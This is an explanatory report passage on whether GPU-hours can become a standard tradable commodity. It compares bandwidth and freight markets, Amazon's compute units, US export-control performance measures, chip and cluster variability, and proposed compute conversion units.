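Many network operators did not believe their lines were interchangeable. *Is There a Future in Forward and Derivatives Bandwidth Trading?* (Henderson, 1999) quotes Ron Harden of the network company Williams, who accepted that electricity was uniform but insisted that "a DS-0 mile is not a DS-0 mile". (A DS-0 is the capacity of one telephone call.) Lines differed in security, in backup routes and in how quickly an operator could connect a customer. A Boston Consulting Group study commissioned by Williams found no common unit of exchange and only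 15 to 20 suppliers on any route. Williams had profit margins to protect, just as Enron had a trading business to build, but the objection was serious. In January 2001 the industry's draft master agreement still lacked a standard for service quality, such as how many seconds of errors a buyer had to tolerate and what the seller owed beyond that.

The other dispute was over whether anyone needed to hedge. Marcus de Ferranti of the bandwidth exchange Band-X told Henderson that better equipment kept increasing capacity, so prices would not swing as they do for oil or coffee. Tom Gros of Enron replied that power companies used to say the same, and that nobody can observe volatility until there is an open market.

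*Energy Merchants Cease Bandwidth Trading* (Long, 2002) reports that after Enron went bankrupt at the end of 2001, the other energy companies stopped trading under the standard contract and closed out their forward deals in cash. Enron's failure was not the only reason, since Reliant, another energy company, had already cut back its bandwidth business in late October. Its spokesman blamed abundant capacity, too few pooling points, and network operators who would promise their best efforts but not firm delivery, with damages if they failed. Prices had been falling steadily for a long time, so buyers had little reason to lock them in.

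Electricity traders had started with a common grid that already connected buyers with sellers, and in 1996 federal regulators had ordered utilities to open their lines to competitors on equal terms. Enron, by contrast, had to persuade rival networks to connect, and many of them saw a standard product as a threat to their margins.

### A reference that changes with the fleet

Ship hire cannot be stored either, and ships differ. For each class of dry bulk carrier, which transports cargo such as iron ore, coal or grain, the Baltic Exchange in London defines a reference vessel by features such as size, speed and fuel consumption. Each working day, shipbrokers estimate what that vessel would earn on set routes, and the exchange publishes the averages. Owners and charterers of real ships negotiate up or down from these averages, and forward freight agreements, the industry's counterpart to futures,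 settle in cash against them.

Shipowners tend to replace old vessels with larger and more efficient ones, so the exchange updates its reference vessels to keep them similar to the ships people hire. In 2014 it raised the carrying capacity of the reference vessel for Capesize ships, the largest class it tracks in this way, from 172,000 to 180,000 tonnes. It later raised the Panamax reference from 74,000 to 82,500 tonnes. A larger ship usually earns more per day, so the published rate can jump on the day of the switch even if the market has not moved. Traders whose contracts run past that date need to know beforehand which vessel will set their price.

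Oil traders faced a similar problem when production from the Brent field in the North Sea declined, because a smaller supply would have been easier to corner. In July 2002 Platts, which publishes the Brent benchmark price, added oil from two other fields, Forties and Oseberg, to the benchmark, according to the Energy Information Administration.

These markets suggest that a compute contract would have to specify five things: the place of delivery, the hours covered, the contract's duration, the firmness of supply, and a reference unit with a replacement rule that traders know in advance. The Western Hub contract fixes the first three in about a page. Bandwidth traders could not get sellers to commit to firmness. Electricity never needed a replacement rule because a megawatt-hour is the same now as in 1996, but compute would need one because chip makers bring out new models far faster than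 shipowners renew their fleets.

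## How did earlier standard units of computing power fare?

Cloud companies, exchanges and export officials have all tried to rate different computers on one scale. Amazon used a unit based on a 2007 processor for several years, then dropped it. Two exchanges tried to trade cloud capacity, but neither built a lasting market. The US government's effort has lasted longer. It has used three successive measures since the early 1990s to decide which computers and chips need an export license.

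### Amazon's compute unit

In mid-2006 Amazon began renting out computers by the hour through a service called EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), which offered a single size. According to the launch announcement, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, 10 cents an hour bought a "virtual CPU" equal to a 1.7 GHz Xeon, with 1.75 GB of memory, some disk space and a network connection. A CPU, or central processing unit, is a computer's general-purpose processor. Intel's Xeon and AMD's Opteron were common server CPUs.

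Amazon added larger machines in 2007 and introduced the EC2 Compute Unit (ECU) so that customers could compare them. The original machine became the "Small" size, with one ECU, while "Large" had four and "Extra Large" eight, according to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business. Amazon defined one ECU as the capacity of a 2007 Opteron or Xeon processor running at 1.0 to 1.2 GHz. Broadcom's *Compute Units in the EC2 Instance Hours report* reproduces Amazon's explanation that EC2 would run on several kinds of hardware over the years, and that Amazon wanted to give customers a consistent amount of CPU capacity on all of them.

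Customers did not find Amazon's EC2 Compute Unit (ECU) consistent. Yellow Bricks (2010), a blog on virtualization software, described tests in which the MySQL database ran significantly slower on Amazon machines with 2 GHz Opterons than on machines with 2.66 GHz Xeons, which also had six times as much cache (small, fast memory on the chip). In 2013 the monitoring company Datadog, in *Are All AWS ECUs Created Equal?*, also found that performance per ECU varied with the physical processor, and that Amazon had published few details of how it set the ratings.

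Amazon said it used several benchmarks to keep the ECU consistent, and it described the unit as a relative measure of integer arithmetic. Two processors with the same scores on Amazon's tests could still perform very differently on other tasks. For example, a database that constantly looks up stored records may gain more from a large cache than from faster arithmetic. The ECU also left out memory, storage and networking, which customers were renting as part of the same machine.

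Amazon replaced the ECU with the virtual CPU, or vCPU, in 2014. On most of its machines, one vCPU is one of the two threads, or streams of instructions, that a processor core can handle at once. InformationWeek's *Amazon's 'Virtual CPU'?* objected that this left users with no firm measure, because a virtual CPU was whatever Amazon chose to offer in a given series of machines. That is true, but the vCPU, unlike the ECU, isn't meant to represent a fixed amount of computing power. Amazon names the processor in each type of machine, and customers test their own software on it. The GPU-hour works in much the same way, since it specifies a chip model and buyers find out for themselves how fast a particular job will run.

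*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the ECU and Microsoft's similar Azure Compute Unit. Both rate a machine from its specifications or a one-off benchmark, so the ratings don't reflect slowdowns when a processor overheats or other customers use the same server. Li and colleagues want to sell a metering system that measures such losses, but their objection also applies to several of the units companies now propose for GPUs.

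### Two exchanges for cloud capacity

Amazon could define the ECU as it liked because it was the only seller, but an exchange needed a unit that competing providers and their customers would all accept. In 2014 CME Group agreed to develop an exchange and a price index for cloud capacity with 6fusion, a North Carolina company that made software for metering computer use. Their unit was 6fusion's Workload Allocation Cube, which combined processing, memory, storage, disk traffic, traffic within the local network, and traffic to the outside world into one number.

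A composite of this kind covers what the ECU omitted, but someone has to choose the weights. For example, a unit might give one point per processor core and one point per 4 GB of memory. A server with 8 cores and 16 GB would score 12, and so would a server with 4 cores and 32 GB. A customer whose database needs 32 GB cannot use the first server, while a customer doing heavy calculation would pay more for it than for the second. A provider who had agreed to deliver 12 points would supply whichever server was cheaper, just as a corn seller delivers the cheapest permitted grade.

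6fusion could partly avoid the problem because it metered what customers consumed and because an index needs only an average price. But the plan depended on providers quoting prices in cubes, and Amazon and Microsoft were already selling machines from their own price lists. CME never listed a futures contract on the unit.

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, tried physical trading. In 2015 it opened the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, set up with Zimory, a Berlin software company. Providers offered processing, memory and storage in separate standard units, so no one had to agree on how to weight them, and buyers could choose the country where their data would be stored. Deutsche Börse closed the exchange in 2016 because it attracted too little business. A workable unit was evidently not enough to draw customers, since large ones could already rent capacity from the big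 cloud companies within minutes, and standard units did not remove the work of moving software from one provider to another.

### Counting operations for export control

Export officials do not need buyers to accept a unit. They need a number that separates computers useful for designing weapons or breaking codes from ordinary ones, and that exporters can calculate for themselves. In 1991 the United States adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. An exporter took a processor's peak rate and multiplied it by a factor for precision:

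factor = 1/3 + bits/96

A 64-bit operation counted as 1 and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. The exporter used whichever precision gave the highest result, then added the machine's other processors, each at no more than three quarters of its value.

Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limits. Under rules announced in 1995, companies could sell computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual license, or up to 2,000 Mtops to military buyers. President Clinton raised the civilian limit to 12,300 in 1999 and to 20,000 in February 2000. In August 2000 a single limit of 28,000 replaced the civilian and military limits, and it rose to 85,000 in January 2001. A year later President Bush raised it to 190,000, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1995. The usual justification for raising the limit was that machines at the old limit would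 soon be on sale everywhere, so controlling them was pointless.

The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, agreed that the system was failing but did not think higher limits would fix it. In December 2000 it reported that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a buyer could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than the limit allowed. It also considered Mtops an outdated measure. In 2002 it found that the administration had not adequately justified raising the limit to 190,000 Mtops.

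The United States changed the measure in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on a replacement. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or more, the kind that scientific simulations rely on:

APP = weight × peak 64-bit speed in trillions of FLOP/s

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. For a machine with several processors, the exporter adds up the results. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS replaced the old one of 190,000 Mtops. An exporter could now work out a machine's figure from one line of a datasheet, but the limit became outdated just as quickly and had risen to 29 weighted teraFLOPS by late 2018.

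APP also leaves out most of what an AI chip does, because it counts only 64-bit operations. The H100 performs 34 trillion of these per second, compared with 67 trillion operations at 32 bits and about 989 trillion at 16 bits. A chip that could not do 64-bit arithmetic would score zero, however quickly it trained language models.

### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes US export rules, introduced controls aimed at AI chips. The measure it used is now called Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

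TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. Datasheets follow the same convention, so TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of FLOP/s times the number of bits. Exporters must leave out the gain from sparsity and use the precision that gives the highest result.

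An H100 performs about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and each operation has half as many bits, so the TPP is again 15,832. At 64 bits the figure would be only 34 × 64, or 2,176.

The three measures treat precision very differently. The table gives the weight of one operation compared with a 64-bit operation.

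| Measure | 64 bits | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Theoretical Performance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted Peak Performance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total Processing Performance | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Under CTP, a chip that doubled its speed by going from 16 bits to 8 would have scored 67% higher, while its TPP would not change. Chip makers have gained much of their recent speed by supporting shorter numbers. TPP largely removes that gain, so the limit stays meaningful as new formats appear. But TPP also leaves out a benefit to customers, since a company that can run its model at 8 bits gets twice as many operations per hour from the H100 as it would at 16.

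### Chips designed to fit the rules

The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Its 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits gave it a score of 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 GB per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB per second, and then the H800, a similarly slowed H100. Both did 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the originals. Slower connections reduce performance most when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can limit the loss by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less.

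BIS answered in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which removed the connection speed from the test. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license for China. That alone would have invited designers to make several small chips in place of a large one, so BIS added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimeters

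Only silicon made with advanced transistors counts towards the area used to calculate density, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older transistors. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs a license if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a density of 19.4. If Nvidia divided it into five equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,170, under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so the rule would cover all five.

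The rule put weaker chips in a second band, which covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The H20 fell outside the band because its TPP of 2,368 was too low for the first range and its density of about 2.9 was too low for the second.

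The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but it could read its memory at 4,000 GB per second, against 3,350 for the H100. When a language model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than multiplying them, so TPP greatly underestimated the H20's performance on that work. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip with equal memory or connection speeds. The government began granting licenses that August.

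The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory speed to the published limits in January 2026 and eased the treatment of some stronger chips. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulations, officials consider license applications for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review. It has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

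Nvidia designed chips to fall just outside each definition, much as elevator operators had mixed wheat so that it barely met its grade. BIS responded by adding properties to the measure, first density and later memory speed. Each addition made the measure describe a chip's capabilities more accurately, but also made it less of a single unit.

### From single chips to data centers

TPP can also be added up across chips. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule BIS issued in January, would have given most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

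A narrower rule that adds up TPP came into force on November 19, 2026. Since 2009 BIS had held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts the kind of recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

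Significant means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, either in one data center or across several linked ones, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centers count as linked if their operators have networked them to share resources and balance work as one system. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so 758 of them are enough to pass the limit. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on export rules, suggests that industry consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and the method for adding up TPP.

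The rule is based on capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. Suppose a data center rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company for a year and has no other such customers. It stays below the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, yet at 50% utilization the chips perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold in the EU AI Act. A data center that rents 800 H100s to such a company for one week exceeds the limit, although at the same utilization those chips perform only about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

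## How different are two GPU-hours?

Under the US export rules, every H100 has a TPP of 15,832, whatever job it runs and whoever operates it. For customers who rent GPUs by the hour, though, which of two chip models performs better can depend on the job. Even chips of the same model vary in speed, and the clusters that contain them vary more. Providers also sell hours on different terms.

### What separates one chip model from another

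Chip designers differ in how they divide limited silicon and power among arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. The table shows specifications that Li and colleagues collected for their metering system. The last column divides speed by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | FLOP per byte |
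|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | 206 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | 37 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 192 | 5,300 | 896 | 247 |
| AMD MI308X | 233 | 192 | 5,300 | 896 | 44 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 64 | 1,600 | 392 | 235 |

Huawei does not publish specifications for the 910B, so its speed is an outside estimate that could be off by about 6%. The MI308X, AMD's counterpart to the H20, is a version of the MI300X for China with the same memory and links but less than a fifth of the speed.

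Memory size determines whether a job fits on a chip. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 GB. One MI300X has more than enough memory to hold it, but a customer with H100s has to split it across at least two and pay for at least two GPU-hours every hour. The chips have to exchange data, so the speed of the links between them also matters.

GPU-hours also differ in the numerical precision the chip supports. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists circuits for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic in Blackwell, the generation after the H100. An hour on a Blackwell chip is worth more to a customer whose model still gives good answers at 4 bits than to one whose model needs 16.

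### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate how speed and bandwidth together limit a job with the roofline model, which sets a minimum run time:

run time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the limit. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of speed. A chip can run no faster than the lower of its peak calculation speed and its bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the job performs on each byte. On a graph, this limit rises with the number of operations per byte, then goes flat at the chip's peak.

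Suppose chip A performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and moves 2 TB of data per second, while chip B performs 500 trillion FLOP/s and moves 4 TB per second. Job 1 needs 10^18 operations and moves 1,000 TB. Job 2 needs 10^17 operations and moves 4,000 TB.

| Job | Chip | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data | Minimum run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | A | 1,000 s | 500 s | 1,000 s |
| Job 1 | B | 2,000 s | 250 s | 2,000 s |
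| Job 2 | A | 100 s | 2,000 s | 2,000 s |
| Job 2 | B | 200 s | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |

An hour on A is worth two hours on B for job 1 but half an hour on B for job 2, so no single conversion rate is right for both jobs. The chips would be equal only for a job with 250 operations per byte, where both would reach 500 trillion FLOP/s.

Language models do both kinds of work. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model performs many operations per byte when it processes a prompt, and can come close to a chip's peak speed. When it writes an answer for one user, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, it performs only one or two. At two operations per byte, an H100 can reach at most 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak. An H20 can reach 8 trillion and would write the answer up to 19% faster, although the H100's peak speed is 6.7 times the H20's.

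Providers usually process requests from many users at once, so each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. If serving 32 users together raised the number of operations per byte read to 64, the H100 could reach 214 trillion FLOP/s, 45% more than the H20, which would be limited to its peak of 148 trillion. The right conversion rate between the two chips therefore depends partly on how busy the service is.

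The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth varies widely even among one company's GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers 102 GPUs, with ratios from about 4.5 to 490 operations per byte at 16-bit precision. The same job can therefore be limited by bandwidth on one chip and by arithmetic speed on another (*KernelSight-LM*, 2026).

The rule gives a best case, and real chips may fall well short of it. *ShuntServe* (2026), which describes a system for running language models on rented GPUs, reports that Nvidia's L4 reached about 55 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits in tests, against 121 trillion on the datasheet. The original plan was to predict performance from specifications alone, but the paper concludes that each type of GPU has to be tested first.

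### Benchmarks of different chips

The best-known public tests of AI hardware are the MLPerf benchmarks, which the industry consortium MLCommons organizes. The training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality, so the results depend on the software and the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves. In the round that MLCommons released on November 16, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) compared its new Vera Rubin chips with equal numbers of the previous generation, the GB300.

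In a training test on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, 1,024 Vera Rubin chips took 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s took 8.03. That is about 71 GPU-hours against 137, so one Vera Rubin hour did the work of nearly two GB300 hours. The ratio was 1.6 on two smaller language models, 1.5 on an image generator, and 1.4 on both a recommendation system and a test of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. A single conversion rate should be more likely to hold in these comparisons than in most, because one manufacturer built both chips and tuned the software for both, and every job was training.

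The range is wider for inference. In September 2026, a Vera Rubin system produced up to 3.7 times as many results per second as a GB300 system of the same size, according to NVIDIA. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than ten times for AI agents, but that gain is per watt, so it does not apply to GPU-hours.

Better software can also increase how much work the same chip does in an hour. An April 2026 version of NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the GB300's inference output by up to 2.7 times since the previous round. By September, further improvements had raised it by up to another 1.6 times. A conversion rate that was accurate when an exchange listed a contract could be badly wrong by the time the contract expired, even if nobody had released a new chip.

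Comparing chips from different companies is harder. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that the April inference results were only partly comparable because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different models, test conditions and system sizes. In the November training round, Google (2026) published results for both Nvidia GPUs and its own chip, Ironwood, but only Nvidia's chips had results on all seven benchmarks.

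Li and colleagues tried to put chips from several makers on one scale, with the H100 at 1. They rated each chip once from its specifications and once from their own tests. AMD's MI300X scored 1.55 from its specifications and 0.89 in the tests, so the specifications overstated the tested rating by 74.2%. Huawei's Ascend 910B scored 0.51 from its specifications and 0.74 in the tests, an understatement of 31.1%. One MI300X was therefore equal to about three 910Bs by specifications but only 1.2 in the tests.

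They present the gap as evidence for the metering system they want to sell. Outsiders cannot check the test results because the records are private. The gap could also reflect poor weights in their formula for combining the specifications, since they chose the weights by judgment and have not yet fitted them to data. The L4 and MLPerf results are stronger evidence that specifications alone are a poor guide.

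### Two chips of the same model

Small manufacturing differences make some chips from the same production line need more power or run hotter at a given speed, and a GPU slows down when it reaches its power or temperature limit. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large clusters. Within a cluster, where every GPU was the same model, performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%, and a few GPUs were 1.5 times slower than the median. *PAL* (2024), a follow-up on how to schedule jobs around slow GPUs, reports that the slow ones stay slow and that temperature explains only part of the difference.

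Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2026) studied whole jobs as well as single chips in *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*. From December 2024 to April 2025, they repeatedly ran the same four programs on two US research supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier. Before each run, they timed every GPU on a 16-bit matrix multiplication, the main operation in training.

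On Perlmutter, which uses Nvidia A100s, nearly every GPU stayed within 2.5% of its own best time. The four GPUs in a server could differ from each other by 10%, and by 17% in the worst cases. Across the whole machine the spread reached 28%, although without outliers it was about 12% for A100s with 40 GB of memory and 5% for those with 80 GB. Both versions are called "A100", but the 80 GB version was about 7% faster on average.

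The programs' run times varied much more than the chips did. Each run used 64 servers (256 GPUs on Perlmutter). On Perlmutter, the slowest runs of a language-model training program took up to 1.4 times as long as the fastest. On Frontier, which uses AMD chips, the slowest runs of a program that trains a model to recognize extreme weather took up to 2.6 times as long as the fastest, and occasionally 3.2 times.

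The extra time went mostly on communication, particularly the step in which all the GPUs combine their results. In the slowest runs of the weather program on Frontier, that step took up to 24 times as long as in the fastest. Slow chips were not the main reason, since the number of slow GPUs in a job had almost no correlation with its run time. Other users' jobs on the same network caused some of the delay. On Perlmutter, nearly all the runs with a 15% slowdown coincided with one user's large materials simulations. A software update on Frontier in January 2025 made the run times of one of the programs much steadier.

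The main risk is therefore a slow chip for renters of a single GPU and the network for renters of hundreds. If a firm budgets $10,000 for a training job and the run takes 1.4 times as long as expected, the bill is $14,000 even though the price per GPU-hour has not changed. A futures contract on that price would not cover the extra $4,000.

Careful operators can get nearly the same speed from the same GPU model. In the April 2026 MLPerf round, nine companies' results for servers with AMD chips came within 4% of AMD's own, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. But companies tune their machines for these tests and don't usually share them with other users during a run. Silicon Data, which is working with CME Group on a price index for compute futures, concluded from its own tests that the system around the GPU now matters more than the GPU, according to SiliconANGLE's *Seeking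 the Holy Grail* (2026).

### Failures and idle time in large runs

Large training runs also lose time to failures. The GPUs in such a run usually work in lockstep, so when one fails, all of them stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a regular training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers each day. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, with faulty memory the most common cause. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time making progress.

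Bigger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and need about 10 minutes to recover from each one, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. They propose dividing the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when one GPU fails, only its group has to stop. In a test with about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the useful share to 80%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at this scale.

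Some faults do not stop the job, which makes them harder to notice. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by invalid results or silently wrong arithmetic to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. A customer who rents such a server gets all the GPU-hours, at full speed, but some of the results are wrong.

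Even a run without faults does not reach peak speed. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a 2024 result from ByteDance, which reached 55.2% of peak while training a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. If a run achieves 55% of peak while it is working and works 96% of the time, it averages about 53% of peak over the hours the customer pays for. If failures leave it working only 44% of the time, it averages 24%, so the customer gets less than half as many operations for the same rent.

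Failures matter less to customers who need only a few GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. A provider with spare machines can quickly replace one that fails, but a customer with no guaranteed replacement may lose the GPU-hours.

### The same chip on different terms

The hourly price of an on-demand H100 varies severalfold between providers. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI tools for scientific research, collected rates from providers' websites in September 2026. Specialist GPU rental companies charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour, while Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS charged about $7 to $11. The higher price buys some combination of support, reliability and easy access to data the customer already keeps with the provider, but list prices do not show how much each is worth.

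Some of the terms determine whether a buyer can use an offer. A hospital that must keep patient records in its own country cannot use a cheaper GPU abroad, and it may refuse to share a server with other customers. A company that needs 1,000 GPUs on one fast network for two months to train a large model cannot use 1,000 separate GPUs in ten cities instead. A researcher running a short experiment may have none of these requirements and accept cheap spot capacity.

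Several companies have begun to grade providers, much as the Chicago Board of Trade graded wheat. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published a rating system that covers about 90% of the rental market by number of GPUs, with five tiers from Platinum down to UnderPerform. It found the general standard very low. In a narrower test, Nvidia runs standard training jobs on its own H100 cluster and gives the title Exemplar Cloud to rental companies that match the results. According to SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, providers and customers also use Nvidia's results as a reference when they write performance guarantees into their contracts. With such a guarantee, the buyer knows roughly how much work a GPU-hour should do, although the reference comes from the company that sells the chips.

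Billing terms differ too. *Agora* (2025) surveyed ten providers and found that several charge by the second, with separate prices for the GPU, the CPU and memory. It proposes charging for the hardware resources a job consumes instead of the time it takes. The provider, instead of the customer, would then bear the cost of a slow chip or a congested network.

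## How do the proposed units convert one chip into another?

An H20-hour can be worth more or less than an H100-hour depending on the job, so no exchange rate between chips suits every customer, but a common unit of compute requires choosing one. Companies and researchers have tried basing the rate on peak speed, weighted scores, electricity, and the amount of text a model produces. CME Group has avoided the choice by proposing a separate contract for each chip.

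### An hour of one named chip

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) covers one contract on H100 rental prices and one on the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Each contract is for 730 GPU-hours of its own chip, so no conversion rate between the two is needed.

Index publishers still have to define the chip and the rental. CF Benchmarks, for example, uses one H100 SXM rented on demand. The SXM is the version of the H100 for servers whose GPUs connect directly to each other. CF Benchmarks converts all quotes to a price per GPU, so a server with eight H100s at $24 an hour would count as $3 per GPU-hour.

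Chips age at different speeds, so a contract on one chip can be a poor hedge for another. Tunguz, a venture capital investor, tracked the gap between B200 and H200 rents, which shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 and widened to $1.80 by the second quarter of 2026. If a firm renting B200s had hedged in November with a contract on H200 prices, its rent would have risen by $1.52 an hour more than the contract price, or about $1,110 per GPU per 730-hour month. To avoid this, an exchange needs a new contract for every important chip, and each one starts with no traders.

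### Peak speed

The most common conversion compares peak speeds at 16 bits:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 16-bit speed of the chip ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s)

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI hardware, uses H100-equivalents to compare computing clusters. Lynx Cortex, an online study guide that draws on Nvidia's documents, lists the B200 at about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so one B200 counts as 2.28 H100s. One MI300X counts as 1.32 H100s. The TPP measure in US export rules gives the same ratios because it multiplies the same speeds by the number of bits in each operation.

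Adding up chips this way hides what a cluster contains. State of AI's *Compute Index*, a list of large AI clusters, lists Tesla's Cortex at about 66,000 H100-equivalents, which could mean 66,000 H100s or about 29,000 B200s. It lists Colossus 1 as having 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. By peak speed, that is 200,000 H100-equivalents, although an H200 has 76% more memory than an H100.

The conversion rate also depends on the choice of 16-bit precision. At 4 bits the B200 reaches about 9,000 trillion FLOP/s. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so it would run the same model at 8 bits and at most 1,979 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity. For a customer whose model works well at 4 bits, a B200 is therefore worth up to 4.5 H100s.

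Li and colleagues report that CME Group and Silicon Data announced a "Standardized Compute Unit" (SCU) in May 2026. One SCU was an H100 working at 16 bits for an hour. Preset coefficients converted other chips into SCUs, but Li and colleagues' comparison of units lists no coefficients. Early plans included contracts of 30,000 units.

CME Group and Silicon Data themselves seem to describe a simpler arrangement for the contracts. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes each contract as tied to an index of hourly rents for one chip, which requires no conversion. Silicon Data (2025) introduced its H100 index as a daily benchmark of rental prices. The company also has SiliconMark, a test of how much work a cluster delivers, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. Silicon Data hopes that adjusting for performance will eventually make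 physical delivery possible. The evidence for the SCU is therefore second-hand, and the proposed contracts do not use it.

The name SCU is also ambiguous, since Li and colleagues found at least five units that use it. Symmetric Research, for example, uses its version to value data centers as collateral for loans. China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud defines one as the speed of a reference GPU multiplied by its bandwidth. Under that formula alone, a chip with twice the speed and twice the bandwidth would score four times as high, even though no job would run more than twice as fast. Tianyi Cloud corrects for this with different weights for different tasks.

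DataCanvas, a Beijing software company, sells compute by the "degree", the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. One degree of compute is 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits for one hour, which is the peak output of an A100:

1 degree = 312 trillion FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.12 × 10^18 FLOP

An H100-hour is 3.17 degrees at peak speed, a B200-hour 7.21, and an MI300X-hour 4.19. Li and colleagues report that DataCanvas already bills customers this way, both in its own computing centers and in others that it manages. Because a degree is a fixed number of operations, it will still make sense when nobody rents A100s. But the ratios between chips are the same as for H100-equivalents, except where DataCanvas adjusts its coefficients using tests on particular kinds of work. It also separately counts the tokens that customers produce.

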